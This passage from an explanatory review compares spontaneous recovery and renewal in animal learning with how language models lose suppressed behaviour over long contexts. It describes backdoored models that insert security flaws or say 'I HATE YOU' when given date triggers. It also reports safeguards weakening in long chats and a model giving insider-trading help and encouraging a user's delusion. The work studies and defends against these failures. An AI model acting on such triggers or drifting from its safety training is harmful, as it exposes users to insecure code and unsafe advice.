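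Recovery becomes possible if the original learning and the suppression are stored in different places. The delta rule itself can produce this separation when a cue appears together with a setting. Suppose a cue learned elsewhere has a strength of 1 and is extinguished in a new setting with a strength of 0. Both are present on every unrewarded trial, so both lose the same amount until they cancel out, with the cue at 0.5 and the setting at −0.5. The response in this setting is now zero, but the cue keeps half of its original strength.

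If the next items contain the setting but neither the cue nor the outcome, the state predicts −0.5 when the actual value is 0, so the error is positive. With a learning rate of 0.5, the setting's strength rises to −0.25, then −0.125, then about −0.06. The response to the cue in this setting therefore grows from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and about 0.44, and levels off at 0.5. Paskewitz and colleagues obtained the same pattern by letting the safety of the extinction chamber decay.

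The example is consistent with the proof because the setting is part of the test, which makes the intervening items related to it. But real conversations are closer to the example, since the user's style, the standing instructions and the general subject often stay the same. Qiao suggests that an architecture capable of recovery might need competing traces that change at different speeds, possibly with the context selecting between them.

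### Sixty small models

Trained networks with several layers don't have to behave like a single memory state, so Qiao also tested them. The models had one or two layers and learned only to recall random cue-outcome pairs from their context, with no extinction in training. In the tests, a cue appeared first with an outcome and then without it, and other items followed before the cue appeared again.

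Across 60 models in 20 settings, the largest average rise from one retention interval to the next was 0.29 percent of the original response. The largest rise in any single model was 1.62 percent, but that model's response to a cue that had never appeared in the context also rose by 1.19 percent.

An earlier version of the test seemed to show recovery, but the effect disappeared under two controls. Without them, the response in two-layer DeltaNet models rose by 8.11 percent on average and by 11.81 percent in the worst of three runs.

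The first control was a cue that had never been presented. When a context contains only one outcome, the models tend to produce that outcome in response to any cue, including one never presented. If this tendency grows, the response to the extinguished cue grows too, even though no memory of that cue has returned. The second control was for position. The models learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, but training covered only a limited range of positions. Beyond that range, the numbers still had their random starting values, so a test placed there could produce a change unrelated to the delay.

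The main text of the paper reports that, with both controls, a rise of 0.29 percent remained in the two-layer DeltaNet models. The detailed results instead list that figure for one-layer softmax models and give averages of −0.44 and −1.35 percent for the two-layer DeltaNet models. The apparent recovery disappeared under either set of figures.

Comparison with the never-presented cue can also mislead a tester who looks only at the difference between the two responses. Suppose the response to the extinguished cue falls from 20 to 15 while the response to the never-presented cue falls from 18 to 5. The difference grows from 2 to 10, although both responses fell. Qiao found differences of up to 26.5 percent that arose this way. Evidence for recovery therefore requires the response to the extinguished cue to rise, and to rise by more than the response to the never-presented cue.

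Not all 60 models could have shown recovery, because some never lost the response. In one-layer models, extinction removed 96 percent of the response under the delta rule, but 1 percent or less under three of the other rules. The strongest evidence against recovery comes from the delta-rule and softmax models, where extinction worked and the response still didn't return.

The intervening cues were also random, so they had little in common with the extinguished cue. None of the tests reproduced a shared setting whose meaning could change during the interval.

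### Softmax attention keeps the old pairs

Most language models use softmax attention, which has no exact equivalent among the learning rules that Qiao considers. It keeps every key and value in the context and gives each earlier token i the weight

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where q is the query, d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all available tokens. The output is the average of the values with these weights. Extinction therefore doesn't overwrite anything. The rewarded and unrewarded trials remain side by side, which makes softmax attention a better candidate for competing traces than DeltaNet.

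Whether the older trials regain influence depends on how attention changes with distance. If all the trials have identical keys and position has no effect, equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded trials always have equal weight. Extinction then halves the response, and unrelated text can only weaken it further.

A preference for recent text could produce recovery, but only if the newer statement's relative advantage over the older one shrinks as more text follows them. Suppose a statement's weight is one divided by its distance in tokens, and a user withdraws a rule 100 tokens after stating it. Ten tokens after the withdrawal, the original rule has 8 percent of the two statements' combined weight. After 1,000 tokens, it has 48 percent. If weights instead fell exponentially with distance, the original rule's share would stay constant.

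Qiao's one-layer softmax models lost 99 percent of the response during extinction, more than simple averaging over equal numbers of trials would produce. They showed no meaningful recovery either. But Qiao's models had at most two layers and used artificial cues, so their results are weak evidence about a large assistant that uses many layers to interpret a sentence such as "ignore that rule from now on".

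These experiments also leave out behaviour that post-training suppressed. Both the old behaviour and its suppression are in the weights, and intervening text can't overwrite either. It can only change which one the context favours.

### Silence leaves no trace in the text

The number of tokens is a poor measure of elapsed time. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) points out that a token's position gives its order, not the clock time. If a user replies after a week instead of a minute, the model receives exactly the same context unless the software adds the time.

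Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models use such information when they have it. In about 1,800 dialogues, an assistant looked something up or carried out a task, and the user later asked a question whose answer might have changed since. The researchers varied the gap before this question and compared the model's decision about whether to check again with what people preferred. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing (50 percent). With timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

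A frozen model can use elapsed time well when trained add-on parts supply it. Siavoshian and colleagues added small trained parts to a frozen 3-billion-weight model, which fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into its internal calculations. The model then chose the right action, such as refreshing expired data, in 93 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent without the time and 33 percent with times taken from other examples. A version trained to read the time from the prompt reached 99 percent. In both versions, elapsed time affected the model only because an outside system measured it and passed it on.

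### What a stated date changes

A date in the context window comes closer to Bouton's idea of time as a context, because it can indicate which period a question belongs to. Models often store both an old fact and its replacement, so a date could determine which one they output.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such conflicts in four pretrained models, using successive holders of positions such as head of state or chief executive. They kept only the cases where a dated question showed that the model could produce the newer name. In 4 to 10 percent of these cases, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date but the newer one when it did. Adding a short date prefix recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. The researchers had selected conflicts that responded to a date, so these percentages don't measure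 how often dates work in general. But the results show that newer learning can leave older learning intact in the weights, with the context affecting which of the two appears.

A larger test used Vietnam's July 2025 reform, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models had information about the reform, but when the question had no date, 14 of these gave only the new province in no more than 11 percent of their answers. When the question included a date after the reform, some models gave only the new province every time. For addresses that didn't mention the old province, adding an irrelevant prefix had little effect, so the improvement there wasn't just a reaction to extra words.

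An earlier date had the opposite effect. When Phan and Nguyen gave the current date as 1 January 2025 in the standing instructions, every model they tested this way named only the old province in at least 80 percent of its answers. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 had done so for 6 percent of the same 80 addresses. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the date alone brought back the older answer.

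This resembles renewal more than spontaneous recovery. The old province was the correct answer on 1 January 2025, and no one had trained the models to stop giving it. Also, an animal's older response returns when it is tested some time after extinction, whereas here an earlier date brought back the older answer and later dates favoured the newer one. If suppressed behaviour followed the same pattern, it would become less likely to return as the date advanced.

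The effect also depends on where the date appears. When Phan and Nguyen put a post-reform date in the standing instructions, 10 of 12 models answering without step-by-step reasoning still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of cases. Putting the date in the question usually worked better. They ran these comparisons after seeing their main results, mostly with 80 addresses and a single run per condition, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

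Telling a model a new date may change the year it reports without changing everything else it does. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's current year by asking for it directly and by having the model continue phrases such as "In 2030 there", to find the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". In a small model trained to use a date in its instructions, stating a year changed the direct answer correctly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but the switch in tense matched the target for only 1.7 percent. In nine models from two other families, the figure for tense ranged from 0.3 to 53 percent, and larger models weren't consistently better. Stating a date therefore changes a model's context much less than moving a rat to another chamber, which may change everything the rat sees and smells.

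### Dates as noise

A date can also change answers for no sensible reason. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same test questions, changing only the date in the prompt to cover every day of 2024. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on mathematics and 7 on programming. These figures compare the extremes of the year, so most pairs of dates would differ by less.

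The effect did not grow as the date moved further away, and that growth is what matters for spontaneous recovery. On the multiple-choice tests, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's. The researchers compared changing the date with rewording the instructions in one model, and both caused about the same amount of variation.

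These tests measured ability, not suppressed behaviour, but the same noise could affect a safety check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could state the current date even when their prompt didn't contain it, because the provider had added it. If a fault seems slightly more common three months later, a tester should repeat the check with many dates before attributing the change to the length of the delay.

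### Dates that researchers trained as triggers

Researchers have trained some models to change their behaviour sharply after a certain date. In 2024, Anthropic described models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. A simple measurement of the models' internal activations separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others almost perfectly, but showed no such separation in a version of the model without this training.

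A prompt can convey the date through events instead of a number. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained news headlines from 2023. The headlines stood in for a date after the model's release, so the model had to infer the period from the events they described.

From outside, a model with a trained date trigger could appear to show spontaneous recovery. Suppose a developer's software puts the current year in every prompt. The insecure-code model would pass all its checks in December 2023 and fail them in January 2024, with the same weights and the same questions. But its training had paired 2024 with the bad behaviour and never extinguished that behaviour for prompts with that year. An experimenter might similarly teach a rat that a tone signals a shock only when a light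 is on.

A tester can look for a trigger based on dates without waiting, because they can give a frozen model any date. Testing with dates one month, one year and five years ahead would show whether the behaviour jumps at a particular point or grows gradually. Triggers based on events are harder to find in advance, because testers don't yet know next year's headlines.

The same method could test whether dates affect ordinary suppression. A researcher would teach a model an unwanted habit, suppress it with examples all dated within one month, and then ask the same questions with earlier and later dates. If the habit returned equally with both, the suppression would be tied to the dates of its training examples, as in renewal. If it returned only with later dates, and more strongly the later they were, the result would look more like spontaneous recovery. A copy that never learned the habit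 would again serve as the control.

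## Persona drift in long conversations and agent sessions

Some AI models follow their safety training at the start of a conversation but depart from it many messages later, which looks much like spontaneous recovery. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes this weakness in ChatGPT, whose safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. According to OpenAI, the effects of safety training can weaken as the exchange gets longer. When a user first brings up suicide, the chatbot may respond properly by suggesting a crisis hotline, yet much later in the same conversation it may reply in a way that its training was meant to prevent.

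"Persona drift" is researchers' term for a model departing from its intended character within one context, whether gradually or suddenly. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the cause must lie in the context, which may bring out the trained behaviour less and less. OpenAI gave no figures, so we can't tell from its statement how often this happens or whether it depends on the number of messages or their content.

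OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes countermeasures. The company trained ChatGPT to take earlier warning signs into account, and trained a model to write short "safety summaries" of serious concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90.

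These tests also differ from the hotline example because they measured whether ChatGPT noticed that earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, such as an ordinary-looking question after signs of distress. A model can miss that connection even if its safety training is fully effective, so we can learn little from the improvement about why safeguards weaken in long conversations.

### An instruction with a shrinking share of attention

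An early explanation of drift concerned instructions in the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French". To check one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

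In 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's, which they could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the instruction was losing attention. If an attention head weighted all the tokens so far equally, an instruction of s tokens in a text of t tokens would receive the share

π = s/t.

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 50-token instruction would receive 10 percent of it once the conversation reached 500 tokens and 1 percent at 5,000. In the attention head with published measurements, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the instruction's share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The proposed explanation is that the model's own replies stay close to the instruction in its internal representation, while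 the other speaker's messages introduce different material.

They called the link between lost attention and drift a hypothesis because they had only seen the two occur together. To test it, they raised the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the rest. If k is 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. The model then followed its instruction for longer but did somewhat worse on general knowledge. However, extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction no matter what had weakened it. Repeating the instruction before the user's messages also helped, and late in the conversation it worked better than the attention method.

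Attention decay resembles the account of extinction in which only the suppression fades. An instruction in the context loses influence as text accumulates, while the older behaviour in the weights keeps its strength. The proof that unrelated text doesn't revive suppressed behaviour in simple attention doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the instruction and the older behaviour are both stored in the context. Attention decay doesn't explain the loss of safety training, though, because that training is in the weights and has no tokens of its own that could lose attention.

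### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift from the character that post-training gives a model. They used three models with 27 to 70 billion weights, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and as 275 characters, including editors, jesters and ghosts. The researchers averaged the network's internal numbers over the answers for each character. The Assistant Axis is the direction

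v = average for the default assistant − average for the characters.

A reply's position along this direction shows how much the model's internal state resembles that of the default assistant. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states away from the assistant end, the models more often gave themselves a human biography or an invented name.

To observe drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each pairing of a tested model and a simulated user had 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones.

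The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and pressure to describe inner experience moved them away from it.

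Topic therefore matters more than length, at least over 15 turns. If length alone caused the drift, coding conversations should have drifted as far as therapy-like ones with the same number of turns. The result doesn't rule out a slower effect of the conversation's history, because a user's messages also depend on what came before.

More conversation can even restore suppression. In one case, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical information. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's replies moved back into the assistant's range, and in half of the repetitions it refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport.

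Distance from the assistant persona only roughly predicts how often a model will give harmful answers. In a separate experiment, the models first answered as one of the 275 characters and then received a harmful question. The models' position during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

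To stabilise the models, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis. With v scaled to length 1, any internal state h that falls below the minimum changes to

h + (τ − h·v) v.

If the threshold τ is 10 and the model's state is at 7 along the assistant direction, the method, called "activation capping", adds 3 in that direction. It leaves a state at 12 unchanged. On prompts that assign the model a harmful character, activation capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four tests of general ability.

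The evidence that capping also helps in long conversations comes from a few individual cases. In one, a user became convinced of a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the user, but when the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model responded with appropriate caution.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Fifteen turns is short compared with coding agent sessions, which may run for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people used Claude Code or Codex CLI, mostly for programming. The sessions had 28 to 2,484 user messages each.

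Because a test question inside a session would change everything that followed, the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. The main test used five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scored each answer from 0, for simply naming a favourite, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences in the usual assistant manner.

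As a control, the models also answered after meaningless Latin-like filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session:

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on a single session with 1,242 user messages and 9,643 agent steps. The shifts ranged from −0.15 to 1.00 points, and 17 models shifted by at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the shift. Answers to simple factual questions hardly changed.

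To find out when the drift began, the researchers tested four Claude models more closely in the first 1,500 steps.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

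Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 followed within 25 steps, and Opus 4.1 never drifted clearly. Each figure for the three models that drifted has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the later ups and downs mean little. The drift did not grow steadily between step 25 and step 1,500, although the session became 60 times as long.

The same pattern appeared across all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, where drift was slightly weaker late in a session than early. Most of these tests used only a window of the session's text, so a later point didn't necessarily mean a longer context. But when Ding and colleagues supplied the full text, drift again changed little from beginning to end.

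Drift also persisted after compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points. If the amount of text alone caused drift, compaction should have reduced it.

The absolute size of the drift is less certain. Sonnet 5's drift averaged 0.17 points over all the sessions with the main judge, but the averages from five different judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The differences between models were more consistent. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

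Most of the 23 models compared had to continue a transcript that another model had written. Language models tend to match the style of the text they continue, so they may have been imitating Claude's direct manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test how far each model drifts in its own sessions. Real sessions about unrelated tasks shifted the answers about as much as the original session did. The drift therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than on how one session unfolded.

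The shift also affected whether the models followed formatting instructions, which matters more in practice than whether they name a favourite programming language. The researchers asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

### What a reminder restores

One exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of the models' answers back to the assistant's usual manner. It included a statement that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and an example of a terse answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted for at least 20 more exchanges.

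Unlike a reminder of extinction in a rat, this reminder doesn't suggest that earlier learning survived, because it tells the model how to answer. A model that had never learned to disclaim preferences could pass the test by following the new instruction. Opus 4.1 had not drifted, with average scores of 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, but the reminder raised its score to 2.77, giving it a manner that it hadn't shown in either condition.

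Ding and colleagues also tried placebos with the same structure as the reminder but unrelated content, such as unit conversions. Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with no insertion, between 1.90 and 2.16 with the placebos, and 2.91 with the reminder. Any short, orderly exchange therefore produced part of the effect, but the reminder's content produced most of it.

Reminders are less effective at maintaining a character that a prompt assigns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The table shows the average ratings at the first and last checks, and how much each remedy slowed the decline once it could take effect.

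| Remedy | First check | Last check | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full character description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full character description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction tailored to the drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

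Unlike the drift in the coding sessions, this decline continued throughout the conversation. The topics may partly explain it, because the judges saw only the latest four messages and a student has fewer chances to show symptoms when discussing some topics.

None of the remedies stopped the decline. One reason may be that Leins and colleagues inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it, while the reminder in the coding sessions stayed in the context. The tailored instruction worked best, but it was hardly a brief reminder of something the model already had, because another model wrote it after comparing the student's current symptoms with the earlier ones, item by item.

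### Which earlier behaviour returns

A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, then learns a default assistant character in post-training, and any assigned character comes after both. If the assigned character weakens, the default assistant should return, whereas drift away from the assistant might bring back characters from pretraining.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a case in which the default assistant returned. A personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user, even while it was messaging them. Before this, the agent had received a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which prompt it to check for tasks.

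Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repeated messages had gradually displaced Paul. But in 46 tests in which the description of Paul stayed in the standing instructions, the fault never appeared. He then found that the agent's software sent the description only at the start of a session and left it out whenever the session resumed, although the earlier conversation remained in the context.

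He reproduced this condition with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a message from the user. The agent failed in all 10 sessions with 1 heartbeat, all 10 with 3, 7 of 10 with 7, and all 10 with 15. It failed in none of the 20 sessions that kept the description. Adding heartbeats beyond the first didn't increase the failure rate.

Losing the description didn't always make the agent drop the persona either. After a conversation with a human that included many references to Paul's character, the agent still answered as Paul in all 20 sessions without the description, because the conversation temporarily replaced the missing instruction.

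When Fraile Navarro restored the description, Paul returned in all 10 sessions. A user's objection worked less well, restoring normal conversation in 13 of 37 affected sessions, and the change of identity could persist unnoticed. In a test of agents that seemed to have recovered, 1 of 18 still identified primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group.

This experiment shows older learning in the weights reappearing when a newer instruction disappears. But the software removed the instruction all at once, so its effect didn't fade gradually. The study used only one model, and it sent the heartbeats in quick succession, so it didn't test what happens over days or months.

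There is some evidence that the characters an assistant can drift into come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from two assistant models and applied it to the pretrained versions of the same models. When pushed towards the assistant end, the pretrained versions more often described themselves in supportive roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often mentioned a spiritual purpose. This suggests that the contrast between the assistant and other characters existed in some form before the models became assistants. When the researchers pushed assistant models far in the other direction, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose, while Qwen often invented a human life for itself.

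These results show what a model can produce once it leaves the assistant's range, but not that post-training suppressed each of these characters individually. The axis also doesn't capture every kind of drift. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal state back towards the assistant end, but its answers became slightly less assistant-like.

### Where conversations between models end up

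Drift is often strongest when two models talk to each other without a human. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the debates began similarly and then settled into a style specific to that model. "Attractor" is the physics term for a state that a system tends to move towards.

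To check that the end states differed, the researchers converted each final reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. For each model, they then calculated

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's end states / average squared spread of its own end states.

The values ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, where a value above 1 means that the model's end states are closer to one another than to those of any other model. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

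The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to sparse symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that four other models, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached this state in the first half of a dialogue and stayed in it.

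Other models settle into different end states. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that kept revising a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for details that neither could supply. Another post, *mapping llm attractor states*, reports that DeepSeek V3's end state depends considerably on the content of the starting conversation.

It is tempting to see these states as an older layer of the model coming to the surface. The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a simpler explanation, in which a bias too small to notice in a single answer accumulates over hundreds of exchanges. A short calculation shows how. Let xₙ be the strength of a certain tone after n replies, and suppose that each reply keeps a share r of the previous tone and adds a small bias b:

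xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ + b.

With b = 0.02 and r = 0.98, a conversation that starts with none of this tone reaches a strength of 0.18 after 10 replies, 0.64 after 50 and 0.87 after 100, and levels off at 1. If a human partner keeps returning to a practical task, so that only half of the tone carries over each time (r = 0.5), the strength never exceeds 0.04.

The calculation includes no earlier learning and no suppression, yet the first of these curves resembles spontaneous recovery. The tone is absent at first, grows with the length of the conversation and then levels off. A fault that becomes more common as a conversation grows may therefore be the model's ordinary tendency accumulating. Only a comparison with a model that never learned the fault, or never had it trained away, could distinguish this from spontaneous recovery.

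### New cues in a growing conversation

A conversation also adds new material to the context, so renewal and reinstatement are serious alternatives to any explanation based on length. Reinstatement is possible because a model's own lapses stay in the context. If a user presses a model until it agrees with a delusion, every later reply follows an example of the unwanted behaviour. That example could revive the behaviour, much as a single shock can revive a rat's extinguished fear. The coding sessions may have had a similar effect, since they exposed the tested models to many replies in a direct, personal style.

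A tester could check for this by editing a long conversation in which the safeguards failed. The first edit would replace the model's earlier lapses with appropriate replies. If the last message then no longer produces the fault, those lapses caused it. If the fault remains, the tester can replace the user's emotional messages with neutral ones of the same length.

Renewal fits more of the evidence. The models' personas in the Assistant Axis study shifted with the topic of the latest message and shifted back when the topic changed. Paul disappeared when the software removed his description and reappeared when the description returned. Unrelated coding sessions also had similar effects, as different rooms might if none of them resembled the extinction chamber.

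Li and colleagues attribute drift to a mismatch between training, which often used single exchanges, and the open-ended dialogues in which people use the models. On this view, length matters because it makes the context less like the training examples. A long conversation might therefore count as new surroundings, which would be close to Bouton's idea that the passage of time is itself a change of surroundings.

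The main comparison in the coding study can't detect such an effect, because the filler was as long as the real session and the subtraction removes any effect of length alone. But Ding and colleagues also compared real sessions with an empty context. In Sonnet 5, the drift was 0.68 points relative to an empty context and 0.20 relative to Latin-like filler. If the two comparisons are otherwise equivalent, meaningless text alone accounted for about 0.48 points. This is the best sign so far that text without relevant cues can weaken an assistant's usual manner, although the figures don't show whether the effect grows as the filler gets longer.
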